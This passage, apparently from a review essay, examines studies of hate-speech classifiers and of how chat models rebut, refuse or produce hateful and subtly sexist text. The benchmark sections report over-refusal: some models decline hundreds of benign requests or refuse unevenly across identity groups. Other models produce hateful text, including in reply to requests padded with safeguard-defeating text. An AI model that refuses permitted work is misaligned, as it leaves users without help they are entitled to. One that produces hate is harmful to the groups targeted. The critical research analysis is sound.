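The amount of training data could also explain the advantage, since the guard models probably learned from far more than 800 examples. Besides containing a different kind of hate, BAN-PL comes from a different website and covers many subjects, while the misogyny comments all concern one controversy. A model trained on some of those comments can learn the vocabulary of that controversy, which would help on the test but not elsewhere. A fairer test would use comments about a different woman on another site.

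The published sizes of the misogyny sets are 693 comments for training, 174 for validation (choosing the settings) and 174 for testing. These total 1,041, which is more than the dataset contains. The text describes a 60/20/20 split, so the 693 probably includes the validation comments. If the same 174 comments were instead used for both validation and testing, the scores for models trained on the misogyny data would be too high.

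In a second experiment, Gajewska trained models to separate misogyny, stereotyping and neutral comments. HerBERT-Guard reached a macro-F1 of 0.742, compared with 0.619 for HerBERT and 0.573 for Polish BERT. Two Polish chat models given only a prompt with definitions scored 0.429 and 0.364. HerBERT-Guard's lead over HerBERT comes almost entirely from stereotyping, where it scored 0.667 and HerBERT 0.316. The test set contains only about nine stereotyping comments. Accuracy, which gives those comments no extra weight, was 78.2% for HerBERT-Guard and 75.3% for HerBERT, a difference of five comments.

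## How chat models answer hate and produce it in subtle form

A chat model also has to reply to hate from its own users. Some make a hateful claim, such as that women ruined society by going out to work. Others ask for an essay or a joke about a group.

The model can refuse to discuss the claim, rebut it, stay neutral, or agree and add reasons of its own. A neutral reply might ask what the user means or give employment figures without comment. When a user asks for a hostile text, some models write it but put a warning at the top, which makes the response hard to classify as refusal or agreement.

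Studies that count only hateful replies score a refusal as highly as a good rebuttal, while studies that measure how often a model refuses count the rebuttal as a failure. *The Safety Divide*, by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, for example, rewarded refusals when it scored 17 open models and two closed ones on requests for antisemitic and dangerous content. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99 out of 1, partly because it refused nearly everything. GPT-5 scored 0.75 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.94.

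GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4o (69% of the time compared with 82%) because OpenAI designed it to give limited, safe answers where it can. ADL accepts that these answers may not have been worse. GPT-5 also had a higher rate of harmful content (26% compared with 0%), but the test found such content by searching for keywords, including "racist", "sexist" and "discriminate", so a model could lose points for calling a claim sexist while rejecting it. ADL also had people review responses, which may have caught some of these mistakes.

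### How older models replied to hateful sentences

In *Decoding Hate*, Piot and Parapar (2025) gave seven models more than 26,000 hateful English sentences without any instruction. They also ran one of the models, Mistral 7B, with its developer's safety prompt, a short instruction to be respectful and avoid harmful content. Annotators sorted 1,600 of the replies by hand. In the table, "neutral" combines follow-up remarks, changes of subject and plain information. The first figure in each cell is for CONAN, a dataset with few slurs, and the second is for DGHS, which has many.

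| Model | Rebutted | Hateful | Neutral | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1% / 27% | 80% / 56% | 19% / 17% | 0% / 0% |
| Vicuna | 84% / 16% | 4% / 58% | 9% / 24% | 3% / 2% |
| Llama 3 | 22% / 15% | 55% / 61% | 23% / 23% | 0% / 1% |
| Mistral | 14% / 4% | 69% / 68% | 16% / 27% | 1% / 1% |
| Mistral, safety prompt | 24% / 16% | 32% / 41% | 10% / 26% | 34% / 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96% / 67% | 0% / 7% | 2% / 13% | 2% / 13% |
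| GPT-4 | 71% / 86% | 0% / 0% | 27% / 10% | 2% / 4% |
| Gemini Pro | 10% / 66% | 1% / 1% | 8% / 5% | 81% / 28% |

These figures overstate how often the models were hateful, because the sample includes only sentences for which a classifier flagged at least one model's reply. They are also dated, since all the models are from 2024 or earlier. But the differences between models are large. Gemini refused far more of the sentences with few slurs than of those with many, the opposite of what we would expect if it were simply reacting to slurs.

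Piot and Parapar also told Llama 2 and Mistral to counter hateful messages. The annotators classed at least 93% of each model's replies as counter-speech. The classifier flagged 18% of Mistral's replies to the DGHS sample as hateful, although the annotators had classed them all as counter-speech.

The classifier made the opposite mistake with polite language, missing hate that was there. Piot and Parapar rewrote 100 hateful sentences politely, and the annotators confirmed that all of them were still hateful. The classifier flagged 75% of the originals but only 17% of the polite versions. When the models replied to the polite versions, the annotators found hate in 18% of Llama 3's replies, while the classifier found it in 3%.

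Piot and Parapar conclude that models give fewer hateful replies when the hate is phrased politely. This seems right for the open models. The annotators found hate in 10% to 26% of these models' replies to the polite sentences, while the classifier had flagged 18% to 57% of their replies to the originals. The results for GPT-4 and Gemini show no drop. The annotators found hate in 4% of GPT-4's replies to the polite sentences and 6% of Gemini's, while the classifier had flagged 3% and 1% of their replies to the originals. These differences are too small to show a rise, given the sample of 100 sentences and the two different measures.

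### Newer models on an older benchmark

Newer OpenAI models produce open hate much less often. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, from September 2026, repeats HateBench, a 2025 benchmark by Xinyue Shen and colleagues that collected hateful text written by language models. The 2026 team asked nine models for texts about 34 groups. Half of the requests were negative and half were positive or neutral, and many included extra text meant to defeat safeguards. Each model gave 1,836 replies.

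| Model | Hateful replies, original study | Hateful replies, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 312 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan 2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly 2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | – | 0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | – | 1,253 |

The repeat used the same versions of Vicuna, Baichuan 2, Dolly 2 and OPT as the original, yet their hateful replies rose by about half, from 2,241 to 3,346. Part of the rise comes from the labelling, which people did in the original and GPT-5-mini did in the repeat. When GPT-5-mini labelled the original replies, it gave about 12% more "hate" labels than people had. The four models also refused much less often in the repeat, for reasons the team couldn't determine. The counts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell even though GPT-5-mini gives more "hate" labels than people do, so that improvement is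 probably real, although OpenAI may have been offering different versions by then.

GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, which produced no hateful replies, each declined more than 1,500 of the 1,836 requests. Only 918 requests were negative, so each model must have declined at least 600 requests for positive or neutral text, perhaps because of the extra text attached to them. Mistral gave 1,253 hateful replies, so at least 335 of them answered requests for positive or neutral text. Some of these must be labelling errors, since about one in five of GPT-5-mini's "hate" labels was wrong when checked by hand.

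The benchmark is much less informative about subtle hate. GPT-5-mini labelled each reply as hateful, not hateful or declined, with no label for hostility that a reader must infer. The team checked 100 replies from each model by hand and agreed with every label for GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b. But these two models declined about 83% of requests, so the check probably covered only about 17 actual answers from each. The two models may have written polite contempt that GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, didn't recognise.

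### What 15 GPT models wrote about women and men

Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026), in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, looked for this subtler kind of harm in 450,000 completions from OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. They gave each model five unfinished sentences about women, such as "Women can", and the same five about men and about people in general, and had it complete each one 2,000 times. The 15 models include GPT-5 twice, once with an instruction to continue the sentence and once with only the unfinished sentence.

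They argue that safety training has changed the form of discrimination against women without reducing it. They call this "harm laundering" and set three conditions for it. Explicit harm must decline, harmful differences between groups must move elsewhere instead of shrinking, and toxicity classifiers must rate the new text as harmless.

Explicit harm declined in the newer GPT models. Software that groups texts by their vocabulary found 15 topics about rape in the completions from GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, and nearly all of these topics came mostly from the sentences about women. It found none in the completions from GPT-4 or GPT-5.

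Wyer and colleagues also have good evidence that toxicity classifiers miss text that demeans women. They ran Detoxify alongside a sexism detector trained on EDOS and counted the completions that only the sexism detector flagged. People then read a sample of these completions without knowing which model had written them.

| Model generation | Flagged as sexist but not toxic, women | The same, men | Share of the sample that readers found demeaning |
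|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 22.0% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-3 | 29.0% | 6.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5, sentence alone | 0.4% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

For GPT-2 and GPT-3, most of the disputed completions were demeaning, so a low toxicity score is poor evidence that a text isn't sexist. Multiplying the figures for women by the readers' figures gives a rough estimate of how much demeaning text Detoxify missed. The estimate is 17% of completions about women for GPT-2, 20% for GPT-3 and almost none for GPT-4 and GPT-5. By this measure, though, the subtle harm fell along with the explicit harm.

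The estimate is uncertain because the readers saw only 62 disputed completions. Even so, if a quarter of GPT-4's disputed completions were demeaning, the share would be only 1.4%. More seriously, the estimate leaves out anything both classifiers missed. The sexism detector was trained on social media posts and may not recognise condescension in a newer model's polished prose. It also wrongly flagged so many encouraging sentences from GPT-5 with the instruction, such as ones about women achieving whatever they set their minds to, that Wyer and colleagues left that version out of the comparison.

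### Was the harm transformed or reduced?

The main example of transformed harm is about breast cancer. Given only the unfinished sentence, GPT-5 named breast cancer in 701 of its 10,000 completions about men and in none of those about women. Wyer and colleagues say that a group of 1,997 completions about men presents the disease as a men's rights debate. Detoxify and two other classifiers found nothing harmful in them.

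Human readers who looked at 23 of these completions didn't find any demeaning either. Wyer and colleagues accept this, because in their view the harm lies in the difference between the groups. The finding therefore depends heavily on how they interpret that difference. The group's most typical words are "men", "can", "get", "health", "like", "or", "breast" and "cancer", and none refers to rights or feminism. At most about a third of the group's texts name breast cancer, unless the software missed some mentions.

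The quoted example lists questions that the user might have meant to ask, including whether men can get HPV or breast cancer. People ask whether men can get breast cancer because many don't know that they can, but hardly anyone needs to ask this about women. The difference could therefore reflect which questions sound natural after "Men can". Wyer and colleagues also treat HPV as clinically exclusive to women, but the virus infects men too and can cause cancer in them.

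The case also uses REGARD, a classifier that measures how favourably a text portrays a group. The gap between women and men grew with the models' release dates, with a correlation of 0.55 and a wide 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.81. But this calculation ignores which group was portrayed more negatively. GPT-4 portrayed women less negatively than men, which Wyer and colleagues call over-correction, and the calculation counts that as a larger disparity. GPT-5 again portrayed women more negatively, which supports the thesis better. The negative scores may be partly due to GPT-5 writing more about discrimination when the sentence concerned women. Wyer and colleagues think such language raised Detoxify's scores, and it could have affected REGARD as well.

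They say it would count against the thesis if more positive wording had come with greater credibility, more varied topics and more mentions of women with other identities, such as disabled women, because they would expect those changes if women's treatment had really improved. They report that these other measures got worse with GPT-4. However, scores on their credibility measure bunch near the top of the scale, so they treat that measure only as supporting evidence.

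The narrower range of topics is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what is harmful. For every 100 topics in the completions about men, the completions about women had 91 for GPT-2, 106 for GPT-3 and 58 for GPT-4. GPT-4 apparently wrote about women more uniformly, often with stock encouragement. Some readers will find this patronising, and it has something in common with benevolent sexism, but it is a much milder harm than the descriptions of rape it replaced.

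GPT-5's refusals can also be read in two ways. Given the sentence alone, it refused 11.52% of the time for women and 0.59% for men. It explained 967 of its refusals about women, and in 58.4% of those it gave gender discrimination as the reason. Wyer and colleagues see this as harm laundering that begins before the model has written anything. A simpler reading is that GPT-5 recognised a sexist premise and declined to continue the sentence, as safety training is meant to make it do. A single loaded opening could account for all 1,152 refusals about women, which would be 58% of the 2,000 completions for that opening.

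Even if the transformation is real, safety training might not have caused it, because much else differs between model generations, as it does between the censored and uncensored models. Wyer and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have found the cause. They argue that a change in pretraining data alone would have altered the completions about "people" too. But those completions never contained a topic about sexual violence that such a change could have removed. The closest comparison of training methods, between two GPT-3 models, is some evidence against the thesis. The REGARD gap was 0.084 in the model trained without human feedback and 0.019 in the one trained with it.

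The study is therefore evidence that demeaning text fell sharply and that new differences appeared in how the models write about women and men. It doesn't show that these differences are the old harm in another form. To settle this, researchers could ask people to compare matched completions about women and men from each generation of models, without telling them which model wrote each one, and judge whether each completion belittles its subject.

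### Which groups models refuse to attack

A model that refuses more requests about women than about men may protect women better, but only if the requests are equally hostile. To ensure this, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) used an identity-swap test in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*. They inserted the names of 41 groups into the same 800 requests for harmful text and gave the resulting 32,800 requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

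Among the five gender groups, the models refused requests about transgender men and women most often and complied most often with requests about men and women. However, GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference between the gender groups (p = 0.087). Among religions, all the models refused requests about Jews and Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. Among nationalities, requests about Mexicans had among the highest refusal rates in every model, and those about Americans, Canadians and French people had among the lowest.

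This pattern resembles the classification results, in which some models missed hate against women that they caught when the same sentence named trans people. It is compatible with GPT-5's high refusal rate for women in the study by Wyer and colleagues, because that study compared women only with men and used unfinished sentences instead of requests for harmful text. Results for combined identities also suggest that models are slightly more cautious about "women" than about "men". When Khorramrouz and Levy combined two identities that each drew few refusals, the refusal rate stayed near the lower of the two separate rates if one was "men" and near the higher if one was "women".

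The figures for full refusals are reliable, but those for partial refusals are not. Khorramrouz and Levy classified about 72% of the replies by searching for standard refusal phrases, then had the tested models classify the rest. Compared with human labels, this method had an F1 of 98.4% for full refusals but only 55.9% for partial refusals and 53.5% for compliance. It often labeled full compliance as partial refusal. The distinction hardly matters to the people under attack, because if a model writes an essay against them and adds a disclaimer, anyone can delete the disclaimer and post the essay.

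### Do safeguards weaken arguments against hate?

In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) tested whether safeguards make a model worse at arguing against hateful posts. They had Mistral 7B reply to 227 such posts, with and without a safety prompt, in up to two sentences each. The posts were based on messages from a white supremacist forum. Seventeen volunteers rated a sample of the replies.

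Replies written without the safety prompt had more supporting arguments and better logic, and the volunteers found them no less safe. The prompt asked the model to avoid negative content and promote "fairness and positivity", which may have encouraged vague appeals to kindness. Bonaldi and colleagues chose a version of Mistral with little or no safety training, so their result about this one prompt can't be extended to safety training in general.

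When Piot and Parapar tested the same version of Mistral without other instructions, its safety prompt cut hateful replies from 69% to 32% on the CONAN sample and from 68% to 41% on the DGHS sample. An instruction to counter the hate worked better, leaving 4% and 0%. A website that wants rebuttals should ask the model for them directly, since the safety prompt does less to prevent hateful replies and may weaken the arguments.

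Bonaldi and colleagues also found that replies focused on a post's unstated stereotype, or on its openly hateful parts, were better than replies to the post as a whole. But people had checked and corrected the stereotypes before Mistral received them. A model working alone would have to work out the stereotype itself, and models often got this wrong in the tests of implicit misogyny. Only about five of the posts (2.2%) concerned gender, so the study can't show whether the same approach works against misogyny.

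*Think Like a Person Before Responding* (Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025) included more hate against women. It tested how GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command R 7B answered 5,003 hateful texts from a CONAN dataset and 2,000 tweets from HatEval, which covers hate against women and immigrants. The models almost never refused. Only Cohere's model did, on at most 0.9% of the tweets, and gendered slurs seem to have triggered the refusals. Such slurs also sometimes led it to reply as if it were the victim instead of arguing against the post.

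The models' replies were long and hard to read. With a plain prompt, they averaged 52 to 72 words on the CONAN texts, compared with 25 for replies by people who work for campaign groups. The human replies needed about a ninth-grade reading level, while the models' generally needed a college level. Asking for compassion made the replies longer but easier to read. Ngueajio and colleagues didn't compare versions of the models with and without safeguards, so they can't say whether safety training causes the wordiness.

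According to *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), most systems that write counter-speech also respond only to the hateful message, taking little account of the conversation around it or the person who wrote it. The right reply to a remark like the one about lowering standards depends on that context.
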